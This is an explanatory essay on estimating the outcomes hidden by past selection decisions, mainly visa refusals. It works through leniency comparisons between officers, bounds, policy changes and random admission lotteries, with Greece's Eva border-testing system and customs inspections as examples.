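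The study is now out of date as a test of software, but its design led to later work on what people add to a model's advice. A judge who overrides an algorithm may know something that isn't in the file, like the officers in world A, or may only be introducing errors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges in their data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This suggests that impressions from a hearing are often of little use, though the other 10% of judges are a reason not to dismiss them altogether. Visa officers see different evidence and may be better or worse at judging it.

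### Extrapolating to an officer who admits everyone

If an officer admitted every applicant and received files at random, the overstay rate among the people that officer admitted would be the rate for all applicants. No such officer exists, but the way overstay rates change as real officers' admission rates rise may indicate what that rate would be. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) developed this approach for bail decisions.

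The analyst first estimates each judge's release rate, allowing for the court and time at which the judge works, and then estimates the rate of misconduct among the defendants each judge released. Finally, the analyst plots the misconduct rates against the release rates and extends the line to a release rate of 100%.

In the visa example, moving from the strict officer to the middle one adds 100 admissions and 11 overstays, and moving from the middle officer to the lenient one adds another 100 admissions and 14 overstays. If the pattern continues, admitting the last 100 applicants would add 17 overstays, for a total of 77 per 1,000 applicants. The strict officer's admissions account for 35 of those, so about 42 of the 300 applicants that officer refused would have overstayed, and about 258 of the refusals were mistaken.

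Fitting a straight line to the overstay rates in the table instead gives a total of 75, which is almost the same. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because both calculations assume that the last 100 applicants, whom even the lenient officer refused, continue a trend set by the others. If many of them had forged their bank statements, 60 might have overstayed instead of 17, and the three officers' records would not have shown it.

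The size of the gap therefore matters. In the New York data, judges released 72% of defendants on average and some released 85% or more, so the line had to cover only about the last 15 points. The gap may be far wider for red-rated visa applicants, who matter most here. Croydon's officers approved only about half of their applications. If the most lenient officers had approved 65%, an analyst would have had to extrapolate across the remaining 35 points.

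Arnold and colleagues found that correcting for missing outcomes reduced the average squared error of a bail model by about 12.5%. Nobody could observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they calculated this error from the extrapolated averages. The improvement is therefore not an independent check of the extrapolation. They also found that a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants who would have behaved the same way. Correcting for missing outcomes barely changed this gap, and removing it took a separate adjustment to the model's inputs.

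An authority could use the same approach to check whether applicants who would have gone home receive different risk scores depending on their nationality. It can't find this out from admitted visitors alone.

The extrapolation doesn't require officers to agree on who is riskier, so the lenient officer may refuse some people whom the strict one would admit. But each officer must affect the recorded outcome only by admitting or refusing applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* analyses this in terms of instrumental variables, which here are influences that change whether an outcome is recorded without changing the outcome itself. An officer who grants shorter visas, or who warns applicants sternly about the penalties for overstaying, may change how visitors behave and so break this condition.

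Errors in exit records also distort this estimate more than they would a simple average. Suppose the system misses 4% of on-time departures. In the example, 11 of the first 100 extra people admitted overstayed and 89 left on time. The records would show about 15 overstays instead of 11, so the line to 100% would start from figures that are too high.

### Why triage undermines comparisons between officers

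Contraction and extrapolation both require officers to receive similar applicants, but triage deliberately sends them different ones. Suppose junior officers get the easy files and approve 970 of 1,000 applicants, and ten of those approved overstay. Senior officers get the difficult files and approve 600 of 1,000, and 48 of those approved overstay. An analyst who ignored the triage would conclude that visitors overstay less often when officers are more lenient.

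The junior officers' records are consistent with an overall rate between 1% and 4%, and the senior officers' records with one between 4.8% and 44.8%. These ranges don't overlap, so the two groups of applicants must have been different, and treating them as comparable was a mistake. But such ranges often overlap even when assignment was far from random, so an overlap would not show that the groups were alike.

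In Britain and Canada, where software routes the files, comparisons may still be possible within a queue. If every officer working on complex applications takes the next file, assignment inside that queue is close to random, and an analyst can compare those officers. The authority would have to record which queue each file was in and who decided it. It could then test the assumption of near-random assignment by checking whether officers in the same queue received applicants of similar age, nationality and travel history. Arnold and colleagues made this kind of check for judges. The check can't detect differences that are missing from the file, such as a manager passing the most suspicious cases to a trusted colleague.

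Researchers could also compare strict and lenient officers at American consulates, where applicants for visitor visas generally have an interview, according to the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation. If staff send each person to the next free window, applicants meet a strict or lenient officer by chance. The comparison would be weaker if staff sent difficult cases to experienced officers, or speakers of one language to one window.

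No published study appears to have applied contraction or leniency extrapolation to visa refusals. The closest application is the immigration detention study by Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi.

### Filling in outcomes from similar applicants

Other methods estimate a refused applicant's risk from admitted applicants whose files look the same, so they don't need several officers. One is reweighting. Another is imputation (filling in missing data), which gives each refused applicant a predicted outcome.

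A doubly robust estimate combines prediction and reweighting. The analyst predicts an outcome for everyone, compares the predictions with what admitted people did, and uses the weighted errors to correct the total. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants each, officers admitted 900 from the first group, of whom 18 overstayed, and 100 from the second, of whom 10 overstayed. Reweighting gave an estimate of 120 overstays among all 2,000 applicants.

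Suppose a crude model predicts the same 2.8% risk for everybody, or 28 overstays in each group. Among the 100 people admitted from the second group, it predicts 2.8 overstays when there were ten, which is 7.2 too few. Each of those people represents ten applicants, so the correction of 72 raises the group's estimate from 28 to 100. Among the 900 admitted from the first group, the model predicts 25.2 overstays when there were 18, which is 7.2 too many. Each of those people represents about 1.1 applicants, so the correction of −8 lowers the estimate from 28 to 20. The total is 120, as before, even though the model was poor.

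The estimate also stays at 120 if the weights are wrong but the model correctly predicts 2% for the first group and 10% for the second, because the model's errors among admitted people then add up to zero. This kind of estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right if either the model or the weights are right.

Like plain reweighting, it can't correct for differences between admitted and refused people that aren't recorded in the files, so in world A it would still give 3% instead of 9.8%. It also needs overlap, because if nobody admits a certain type of applicant, there are no errors to correct for that type. The method's technical sophistication can make it easy to overlook how much the estimate depends on these two conditions.

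Imputation also makes it easy to forget that some of the outcomes in the database are predictions, not observations. Suppose the strict officer's office gives each of its 300 refused applicants the 5% risk of the admitted ones. Its database then contains 15 invented overstays, and any model that repeats the assumption behind them will look good when tested on the completed data. It is safer to keep observed and imputed outcomes apart. Shen and colleagues tested their models separately on patients whose outcomes were certain and on those with only specialists' estimates.

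### Treating agreement between officers as an answer

When nobody admits a type of applicant, an analyst cannot estimate the missing outcomes from similar people who travelled. One option, which De-Arteaga and colleagues tried on child-maltreatment referrals, is to trust the experts where they nearly all agree. For visas, the analyst would record applicants whom almost every officer would refuse as people who would have broken the conditions.

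Most applications receive only one decision, so agreement between officers has to be inferred. The later method in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* does this by checking how much each expert's past decisions influence the prediction for a given case. If one officer handled nearly all the applications from a small country, a confident prediction of refusal may reflect only that officer's habits. The method treats a prediction as a shared judgement if removing any one officer's decisions would barely change it.

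This is a sensible check, but it can't distinguish 50 independent judgements from one instruction that 50 officers followed. Visa officers work under common guidance and see the same risk flags. Officers in one British centre had to refer all first-time African travellers to a senior caseworker, so any agreement about those travellers would partly have reflected the rule. The paper acknowledges that the observed data can't show whether agreement reflects knowledge or a shared error. It suggests comparing how often different demographic groups receive the confident decisions, but calls the result inconclusive.

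Expert agreement would therefore be a bad source of labels for studying self-confirming refusals. If officers are wrong about an entire group, the method records their mistake as the applicants' outcome, and the next model learns from it.

The comparison behind the method is more useful than the labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one model to predict what staff would decide and another to predict what would happen, then looked for cases where the predictions conflicted. A visa authority could do the same to find types of applicant whom officers almost always refuse but who are predicted to rarely overstay. Either the officers see something the files omit, or they are refusing people who wouldn't overstay. The authority wouldn't know which, but it would have a list of the types of applicant most worth investigating.

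### How different refused applicants would have to be

Instead of assuming that refused applicants are just like admitted ones, or that nothing at all is known about them, an analyst can set a limit on the difference and see what follows. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, expresses the limit in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The symbol Γ (gamma) stands for the largest factor by which the odds may differ between people with the same file whose outcomes are observed and hidden. If the observed risk is *p*, the hidden risk lies between

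*p* / (*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*).

If Γ is 1, there is no difference, and the answer is the same as with reweighting. For the strict officer, *p* is 5%. If Γ is 2, the risk among the refused applicants lies between 2.6% and 9.5%, and the rate for all 1,000 applicants lies between 4.3% and 6.4%, a much narrower range than 3.5% to 33.5%.

The formula doesn't determine Γ. Mansouri has the analyst declare a value, supported by knowledge of the field or extra outcomes. An authority can instead start with the overstay rate that would justify a refusal and calculate how much refused and admitted applicants would have to differ. If it considers a refusal justified only when more than 10% of such applicants would overstay, then to justify the strict officer's refusals it has to believe that the odds of overstaying are more than 2.1 times as high among those refused as among those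 admitted. Officers and their critics could at least argue about whether an interview is that informative.

If files were assigned by chance, we can infer from the other officers' records that between 25 and 125 of the strict officer's 300 refused applicants (8.3% to 41.7%) would have overstayed. Assuming all the applicants had similar files, their odds of overstaying were between about 1.7 and 13.6 times as high as those of the people admitted. Even the lower figure rules out that the officer was choosing at random, although at least 175 of the refusals were mistaken.

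Mansouri focuses mainly on a model's worst errors, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, because past decisions may have hidden exactly those cases. In a test, Mansouri concealed some known loan repayment outcomes, then revealed the ones that contributed most to the uncertainty. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed level of loss, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. A lender or hospital can sometimes recover hidden outcomes from records held elsewhere, but a visa authority mostly can't, because a refused applicant's trip never took place. It could observe such outcomes only by admitting people it would otherwise refuse, though the result suggests which applicants would be most informative.

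Even very wide bounds are sometimes enough to reject a rule. Suppose officers have admitted 95% of one type of applicant, and 1% of those admitted overstayed. Even if every refused applicant of that type would have overstayed, the overstay rate for the whole type would be under 6%. A new rule that refused everyone of that type would therefore be wrong in at least 94% of cases, whatever the missing outcomes are.

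Liu and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how close two groups' rates of favourable decisions are. If no possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing rule one of the best available, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. For someone challenging a visa system, this could be more useful than an estimate of the error rate, because it addresses whether a better system is available. The draft presents the theory but does not yet include the empirical applications.

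### When a visa office moves

Sometimes a government changes how many people it admits for reasons unrelated to the applicants. People who apply just before and just after the change should be similar, so the change can substitute for assigning files at random. Arnold and colleagues note that policy changes could be used this way.

Britain made many such changes from 2007 onwards, when it moved visa decisions from local diplomatic posts to regional or domestic centres. Lindsey's *Who decides who gets in?* (2024) compared visa numbers for 153 nationalities over 60 quarters and found that closing the local office reduced them by 12% to 15%. The formal rules stayed the same, and the timing of closures depended mainly on costs and spare capacity. In the most dramatic case, officials moved Pakistani applications to Abu Dhabi, and the refusal rate rose from 39% to 57%. Inspectors found that officers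 there had refused Pakistanis whose evidence was similar to that of Emiratis they approved. An officer decided that one Pakistani applicant lacked the funds for a short visit, although his bank statement showed more than £34,000.

Lindsey counted visas and didn't study what visitors did later, but the same changes could help to estimate the missing outcomes. An office that refuses 39% of applicants admits 610 of every 1,000, and one that refuses 57% admits 430. If, to use invented figures, 30 of the 610 and 21 of the 430 overstayed, the stricter office prevented nine overstays by refusing 180 more people, so about 171 of those extra refusals were mistaken. The real overstay figures may be impossible to reconstruct for the early transfers, but Britain went on moving visa work until 2019 and has exit records, though flawed ones, for the last of those years.

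The estimate would be wrong if the applicants had changed as well. A jump in refusals may discourage people from applying, and those who still apply may be more determined or better prepared. A new office may also select differently, refusing 250 people whom the old one would have admitted and admitting 70 whom the old one would have refused. The difference between the two offices would then mix these two groups, so it could not be used to calculate an overstay rate for the 180 extra refusals.

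Changes to software can provide the same opportunity. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered a tool that advised officers whether to detain people facing deportation, so that it never recommended release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, releases then fell from around 10% to around 5% of decisions. This is good evidence that a tool's advice can change what officers do. A researcher could also compare how many people were released and then missed a hearing in each period, to study those whom officers would have released before the change but detained after it.

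### Appeals and checks on returning visitors

A successful appeal lets an authority see whether someone it meant to refuse overstays. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 40 win. All 40 travel, and two overstay. The authority now knows that at least 38 of its refusals were mistaken, but it doesn't know what the other 960 people would have done, so the share of the 1,000 who would have overstayed could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 96.2%.

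Appeals would be more informative if judges were assigned to them at random. An analyst could then compare lenient and strict judges, as with officers, and estimate the behaviour after entry of people whom only the lenient judges would admit. The estimate would still cover only refused applicants who appeal.

Visit visas offer little material of this kind. In Britain, Lindsey notes, applicants for longer stays have had broader rights of appeal than visitors, and an inspection in 2010 found that officers were not told when an appeal overturned their decision. An officer could therefore repeat the same mistake for years, even though it had been corrected elsewhere in the system.

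American consulates have for many years checked their visa approvals through what the State Department calls validation studies. Staff sample people who received visas and find out from travel records or by telephone whether they went home. These studies measure mistaken admissions, but telephone checks have a smaller missing-data problem of their own. If staff sample 400 visa holders, reach 300 of them and learn that six stayed in the United States, the sample's overstay rate could be anything from 1.5% to 26.5%, because the 100 people who didn't answer may also have stayed.

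A consulate could learn more from such a study by sampling doubtful cases separately. People whom one officer refused and another later approved resemble refused applicants more than ordinary visitors do. If they overstay no more often than people approved the first time, the earlier refusals look less well founded, though the second officer may have approved them because their circumstances had improved.

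### When a country no longer needs visas

Lifting a country's visa requirement looks like the ideal experiment, since officers stop refusing its visitors. Hungary joined the US Visa Waiver Program in November 2008, when Congress still allowed exceptions to the 3% limit on refusals. American officers had refused about 8% of Hungarian applicants for visitor visas in the preceding fiscal year, according to State Department figures. In fiscal 2016, Hungary was one of four countries in the programme with an overstay rate above 2%, the level at which the Department of Homeland Security began to require information campaigns. Hungary's overstay rate was still well below its earlier 8% refusal rate.

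The two groups of travellers differ in ways that bias the comparison in both directions. If they were the same, the later overstay rate would suggest that most of the refusals had been mistaken, since it should have been at least 8% if all the refused applicants had been certain to overstay.

Many Hungarians who travelled in 2016 would not have applied for a visa in 2008. Some had been unwilling to pay the fee and attend an interview for a short holiday, and they were probably low-risk. Their arrival would lower the overstay rate even if every earlier refusal had been correct. Others may not have applied because they expected a refusal, and they could have raised the rate.

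The later figures may largely omit the refused applicants, whose behaviour matters most for the comparison. Travellers under the programme need an online authorisation, and they must disclose earlier American visa refusals when they apply for it. Someone refused a visa in 2007 might therefore have had to apply for one again in 2016 instead of travelling under the programme.

The conditions of travel and the reasons for staying had also changed. Visitors under the programme can stay at most 90 days, normally can't extend their stay, and give up most of their rights to contest removal. By 2016, Hungarians could work freely in Germany and Austria, which still restricted their access in 2008, so illegal work in America was less attractive. Comparing the months just before and after Hungary joined would reduce this last problem, but not the change in who travels.

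The 3% limit also determines which countries are included in the experiment. Results from those countries are weak evidence about countries where officers refuse half of all applicants, and the limit prevents the experiment from taking place there.

A small American scheme for Haitian farm workers suggests that whether visitors overstay can depend on what they expect to happen next. The government granted only a handful of Haitians seasonal work visas in 2015 and 2016, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours freer immigration. The economists Michael Clemens and Hannah Postel found that all the workers who travelled in 2015 returned on time. The leaders of the association that chose them knew that too many overstays would endanger the scheme. The reported overstay rate for 2016 was 40%. Cato argues that the workers probably suspected that the scheme was about to end, which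 would have removed their main reason to go home on time. This is plausible, but with so few workers it remains a conjecture. If it is right, an authority would have judged Haitian farm workers perfectly safe from the 2015 results and extremely risky from the 2016 results, and much of the difference would have come from the government's own plans for the scheme.

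## Learning by admitting or checking some people at random

If officers never admit applicants of a certain type, records can't show how those applicants would behave once admitted. To find out, an authority has to let some of them in. Exploration means deliberately making some decisions by chance in order to learn from them. A visa authority could draw lots among people it would otherwise refuse, admit those it drew, and record whether they left on time. No authority appears to have done this with visas, but border agencies do inspect some travellers and goods at random, and in 2020 Greece ran a border testing system that relied on exploration from the start.

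### A lottery for a group that officers always refuse

Suppose 500 people of one type apply for visit visas every year. The authority refuses them all because it believes 12% would overstay, but the true rate is 4%. It turns away 480 people a year who would have gone home on time, and it can't discover the mistake from its records.

If the authority admits 50 of the 500 at random, about two will overstay, rather than the six or so expected if its belief were right. The standard error of the estimated overstay rate, which is the typical error due to chance, is about 2.8 percentage points after one year and 1.6 after three, when the authority has admitted 150 people. It could decide in advance to resume admitting the group if no more than three of the first 50 overstay, or no more than ten of the 150.

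| | If the true rate is 4% | If the true rate is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected overstays in one year | 2 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Expected overstays in three years | 6 of 150 | 18 of 150 |
| Chance of the wrong conclusion after one year | 14% | 13% |
| Chance of the wrong conclusion after three years | 4% | 2% |

The draw ignores everything about the applicants, including whatever officers noticed but didn't write down. The people admitted are therefore a fair sample of all 500, and the authority no longer has to assume that outcomes are missing at random. Worlds A and B, for example, had identical records, but if the authority admitted 50 of the 400 refused applicants by lot, it would see about ten overstays in world A and one or two in world B.

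Officers must not choose the 50 themselves, because they would pick the strongest files. The authority also needs reliable information about departures, since unrecorded ones could make the safe group look risky. With only 50 people a year, staff could check each apparent overstay by hand, for example by asking the traveller to show her passport at the consulate after she returns home.

### How much chance a decision rule needs

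Whether the lottery is worth its cost depends on how the authority weighs compliant visits against overstays. Wei's model of one-sided learning provides a way to calculate this. For an authority that tolerates an overstay rate of up to 10%, a compliant visit gains one point and an overstay loses nine. Three years of the lottery lose 30 points if the true rate is 12%, and gain 90 if it is 4%. Admitting the whole group at 4% gains another 300 points a year. Even if the authority kept the group open for only one year afterwards, the lottery would be worth running as long as there was at least a one in 14 chance that the lower rate was correct. (This leaves aside the small chance of drawing the wrong conclusion.)

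When later applicants count for less than earlier ones, Wei's best policy is to admit everyone, without a lottery, until it is time to stop. In Wei's calculations for a decision-maker who tolerates 20% failures, more learning brought little benefit after 100 observed outcomes. A lottery takes longer to reach 100 than admitting everyone does, but it limits the number of overstays in any one year. It can also detect changes in the group's success rate, which Wei assumes is constant. An authority that stops for good after a bad result won't notice if that rate improves because a war ends or an economy recovers.

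A fixed cut-off can prevent this kind of learning. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simulated bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank first lends only to people above a certain credit score. It then trains a model on their repayments and lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. The starting cut-offs ranged from 500 to 800, on a scale from 300 to 820. With a starting cut-off of 650 or more, the final rule was essentially useless, however many repayments the bank had recorded. Some of the lower cut-offs led to nearly the best possible rule.

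Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that retraining may never repair a rule that starts out too strict. Many learning programs change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If everyone the rule admits complies, the data contain no errors, so the next version again refuses everyone the last one refused.

One proposed solution is an "exploring" policy, which gives every type of applicant some chance of approval. The chance can be small, but a very small one makes the results imprecise. If the authority admits only five of 500 applicants, one overstay changes the estimated overstay rate by 20 percentage points. The selection doesn't strictly have to be random, since approving every hundredth file would also work, but anyone who knew the pattern could arrange the files to exploit it.

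A policy can explore without refusing anyone at random. Kilbertus and colleagues note that a bank would waste money by randomly turning down people it expected to repay, and they describe a policy that always approves them. A visa authority lacks outcomes only for the people it refuses, so it only needs to choose at random among people it would otherwise refuse.

Valdrighi and colleagues study a harder case, in which decisions also affect people's later prospects. In their simulated lending market, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The bank uses a model to predict the outcomes of people it rejected, and the researchers' algorithm encourages it to accept enough varied applicants to keep those predictions reliable. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of creditworthy applicants who get loans. Four existing algorithms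 left a gap of 30 to 41 percentage points, while the researchers' algorithm left a gap of three. An algorithm with access to everyone's true outcome left a gap of five.

Each simulated bank started with 1,000 units of money. The bank with the new algorithm averaged 1,246, compared with 1,157 for the one that saw all outcomes and about 1,625 for one that only pursued profit. Much of the shortfall relative to the profit-only bank seems to come from the fairness requirement, since the bank that saw all outcomes also fell short. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm met the target of a five-point gap, though the new one did better than most, with 12 points. In one test, the bank that explored most accepted too many people and ended up with the largest gap.

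These results come from simulations that combine real data with simplified assumptions about how people's circumstances change. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps, far more than the experimental decisions a visa authority could make about one group. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning through live decisions may not be feasible where the consequences are serious.

### The Greek border in the summer of 2020

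In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about one in six arriving travellers for COVID-19. Other countries tested travellers at random or restricted them by country of origin, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Greece used a system called Eva to decide whom to test. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Eva's designers Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes the version that ran at 40 ports of entry from 6 August to 30 October. In August and September, it handled travellers from about 41,830 households a day and used about 5,400 tests.

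Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival that included age group, sex and region of origin. Eva grouped the travellers into types, estimated each type's infection rate from the last two weeks of test results, and allocated the day's tests. The new results came back after 24 to 48 hours and went into later estimates. Bastani, in *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border*, writes that "today's testing decisions determine tomorrow's data". If Eva had tested only the types with the highest known rates, within days it would have had no recent results for the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak among them.

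The rates were hard to estimate because only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected. If a country had 50 tests, a single positive result would suggest a rate of 2%, ten times the typical one. Raw rates like these were so unreliable that assuming nobody from any country was infected would have been more accurate on average. Eva therefore moved each type's rate towards the average:

estimate = (*S* × *m* + *k*) / (*S* + *n*).

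*n* is the number of tests on that type, *k* is the number of positive results, and *m* is the average rate across types. *S* is the number of tests the average counts for. If *m* is 0.2% and *S* is 300, one positive result in 30 tests gives an estimate of 0.5% instead of 3.3%. With 100 positive results in 3,000 tests, the estimate is 3.0%, because the 3,000 tests outweigh the 300 that the average counts for.

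The same formula would help the authority that wrongly excluded 76 of 1,000 safe groups after 25 admissions each. If the formula gives a 4% average the same weight as 50 admissions, a group with three overstays in 25 has an estimated rate of 6.7%, and the authority keeps admitting its members. Fewer than one safe group in 1,000 would have an estimated rate above the 10% limit. However, about six in ten risky groups, where 20% would overstay, would pass the first review, instead of one in ten. Later reviews would catch most of them.

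Eva treated the allocation of tests as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find out which slot machines pay best while playing them. Eva gave each type of traveller a score that combined the estimated infection rate with the value of learning more about that type. It assigned the next test to the type with the highest score, and repeated this until there were no more tests or travellers.

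Because test results were delayed, a simple program would keep assigning tests to an uncertain type of traveller until the first results arrived. Eva avoided this by lowering its uncertainty about a type as soon as it assigned a test. Using data from 1 September, Bastani and colleagues show that without this adjustment, the program would have tested over half of the travellers from a type with about 0.5 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% from a type with 2.9. With the adjustment, it tested nearly everyone from the riskier type and very few from the safer one.

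Some of the designers' Greek partners at first thought the exploratory tests were a waste. Charts showing the uncertainty for each type helped explain that a type with few tests might have an undetected high infection rate.

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found, and later in the season it found 1.36 times as many. Compared with testing people according to their country's cases, deaths or share of positive tests, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections at the peak and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many afterwards.

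Greece did not run the other methods alongside Eva, so these figures are estimates of what those methods would have found. Exploration makes such estimates possible because it provides some test results for every type of traveller. Suppose Eva tested 60% of arrivals from one country and found 60 infections, and tested 5% from another and found five. About 100 arrivals from each country were then infected. Testing one in six arrivals at random would have found about 33 of these 200 people, while Eva found 65. Eva was not compared with a system that always tested the riskiest types, so the figures don't show how much exploration itself contributed.

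Visa screening differs from Eva mainly in which people the authority knows least about. Travellers whom Eva did not select for testing still entered Greece, so the missing evidence was about people predicted to be safe, and getting it required testing them. A visa authority lacks evidence about people it believes are risky, and can get it only by admitting them.

### Random checks on goods and travellers

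Customs officers learn whether an importer has understated the value of goods only if they inspect the shipment. They usually rank shipments by the predicted likelihood of fraud and the extra revenue at stake, then inspect those at the top. *GraphFC* (2023) notes that this leaves far more shipments without a label than with one. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Sundong Kim and colleagues tested inspection strategies on several years of data from three African countries. Inspecting a mixture of suspicious and uncertain shipments eventually worked better than inspecting only suspicious ones, because trade patterns changed over time.

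Insurers face a similar problem with fraudulent claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. If one of ten claims has a predicted probability of 40% and the other nine have 5% each, an investigator with time for one claim would have a 47% chance (0.40 / 0.85) of choosing the most suspicious one. The paper adds that comparing methods on real data is hard because it requires a sample of claims already investigated at random.

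Random selection can also help inspectors find their targets. In 2009 William Press studied a search for one rare offender by officers who don't keep track of whom they have already checked. If they check people in proportion to their risk, they do no better on average than if they check everyone with equal probability, because they keep rechecking the same innocent people. The best strategy is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk, so that someone 100 times as risky is ten times as likely to be checked. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) extends this work and concludes that frequent travellers should have a lower chance of inspection each time they pass, since they pass the inspectors more often.

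American border officers measure what their ordinary inspections miss through the Compliance Examination programme (COMPEX), in which they fully examine a random sample of travellers who would otherwise have gone through. Suppose ordinary inspections catch 900 offenders among a million travellers, and full examinations of 10,000 of the others, chosen at random, find two more. This suggests that ordinary inspections missed about 200 offenders and caught 82%. With only two cases found, the true share could be anywhere between about 56% and 97%. The real programme used larger numbers. According to a 2007 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, border officials estimated that several thousand inadmissible people and other offenders had got through in fiscal 2006. Officers turned away more than 200,000 people that year.

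A random inspection is much easier to justify than a random admission. An inspection usually takes minutes and reveals something that is already true, such as whether a suitcase contains undeclared goods. An admission reveals how someone behaves over weeks or months, and the authority can't undo it if she overstays. Random searches also deter smugglers who have learned to avoid looking suspicious, whereas a chance of random admission might attract people who expect a refusal. The law in many countries also lets customs officers search travellers without any particular suspicion, but a visa officer must decide whether each applicant meets the conditions.

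### The case for admitting people by lot

The argument for a visa lottery has five premises:

1. The authority refuses a type of applicant because of an estimate of risk that may be wrong.
2. While it refuses all of them, it gets no direct evidence that could correct the estimate.
3. If the estimate is wrong, the refusals harm people year after year.
4. A small lottery would provide the missing evidence at a limited cost.
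5. An authority that refuses people because of an estimate should test it if it can do so at a reasonable cost.

Together they imply that the authority should admit some of these applicants by lot. The argument doesn't apply to someone refused for presenting a forged bank statement, because that refusal doesn't depend on an estimate about a group. It is also weaker for types of applicant whom some officers already admit, because records of those admissions may provide some of the same information.

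The duty to test is the premise people are most likely to dispute. Someone who thinks a state owes foreigners no justification for refusing them will reject it. But mistaken refusals also hurt residents, such as the Dutch-Moroccan husband whose wife couldn't visit him, so even a government that cares only about its own residents has reason to find out whether it is keeping their relatives away needlessly.

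Critics can also object that one of the people admitted could commit a terrorist attack, even if eighteen overstays in three years may be tolerable. An authority could reduce this danger by excluding anyone with a criminal record or a match on a security list. The lottery would then provide no evidence about the people excluded, and it would still be far too small to measure rare dangers. If none of the 150 people admitted committed a serious crime, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. The objection therefore succeeds when a government refuses a group for fear of violence, since the lottery can't show whether that fear is justified.

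Another objection is that a lottery treats similar applicants differently. Two people with the same job, savings and family ties could apply on the same day, and only one would get a visa. One reply is that this already happens when one officer is stricter than another, but officials regard that as a fault to correct, and a lottery would make it a policy. A better reply is that everyone in the group has the same chance, and those who lose the draw would have been refused anyway. They can still fairly complain that the authority gives them a reason for refusal while ignoring the same reason for 50 others.

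The strongest objection to admitting people at random is legal. Under the EU's Visa Code, an officer must refuse a visa if there are reasonable doubts about whether the applicant intends to leave. For most temporary visas, American law presumes that the applicant intends to immigrate. A random draw doesn't remove a doubt or rebut a presumption, so an officer who issued a visa because of a draw would be breaking these rules.

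Legislators could authorise an exception. New Zealand has used ballots to choose which people from Tonga and some other Pacific countries may apply for residence, and economists have compared winners with losers to measure how much migration raised their incomes. But winners still had to meet the other conditions, so the ballot rationed places and did not override an officer's doubts. Without a change in the law, an authority could suspend a general instruction or risk profile for randomly chosen applicants and let officers decide each case on its merits. This would be lawful in more places, but officers would still refuse some of these applicants, so the authority would learn only how those they approved turned out.

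Critics may also say that a lottery uses people as test subjects. Chien and colleagues point out that random approval can harm the person approved, for instance when a borrower can't repay and ruins her credit record. Visa applicants face a smaller risk of this kind, because they asked to travel and can obey the conditions. Someone who overstays may face removal or a ban, but the authority can warn her beforehand. Residents of the country she visits bear a risk they didn't ask for, which is a reason for a legislature, rather than the visa office alone, to decide on the lottery.

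A lottery might also change who applies. If people hear that one in ten gets in regardless, 2,000 may apply instead of 500. The authority can limit the possible harm by still admitting only 50 and allowing each person one draw a year, but the results will still reflect the new applicants, who may be riskier than the old ones.

Chien and colleagues discuss an alternative called recourse, telling people what they could change to get approval. This works best if the change also affects the outcome. A steady job may give an applicant a reason to go home, but money borrowed for a week to improve a bank statement does not. When nobody knows which characteristics affect behaviour, they suggest combining recourse with some random approvals.

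### Experiments that stop short of a full lottery

Several milder designs are easier to defend, but they measure different things.

| Design | Missing quantity it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all refused applicants of one type | Their overstay rate if admitted | What any particular refused person would have done |
| Lots only just below the cut-off | The overstay rate of borderline applicants | The conduct of people far below the cut-off |
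| Random removal of flags | The refusals caused by the flag and the extra scrutiny | The conduct of people refused either way |
| Blind second review | How often a refusal depends on the officer or on seeing the flag | Whether either officer is right |
| Random full scrutiny of unflagged files | The defects that ordinary handling misses | Whether people with those defects would overstay |

An authority that scores applicants from 0 to 100 and refuses everyone below 50 could admit a random selection of those scoring 45 to 49. If the people admitted comply, it could lower the cut-off to 45 and then test the next five points. Valdrighi and colleagues tried a similar restriction by having their algorithm reject outright anyone whose chance of acceptance was below 25%. In the lending simulation, the gap between groups rose only from three points to five, so most of the benefit remained. This approach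 wouldn't help a nationality whose applicants all score 20 until the cut-off reached them, and it would never reach them if the people scoring just above them turned out to be risky.

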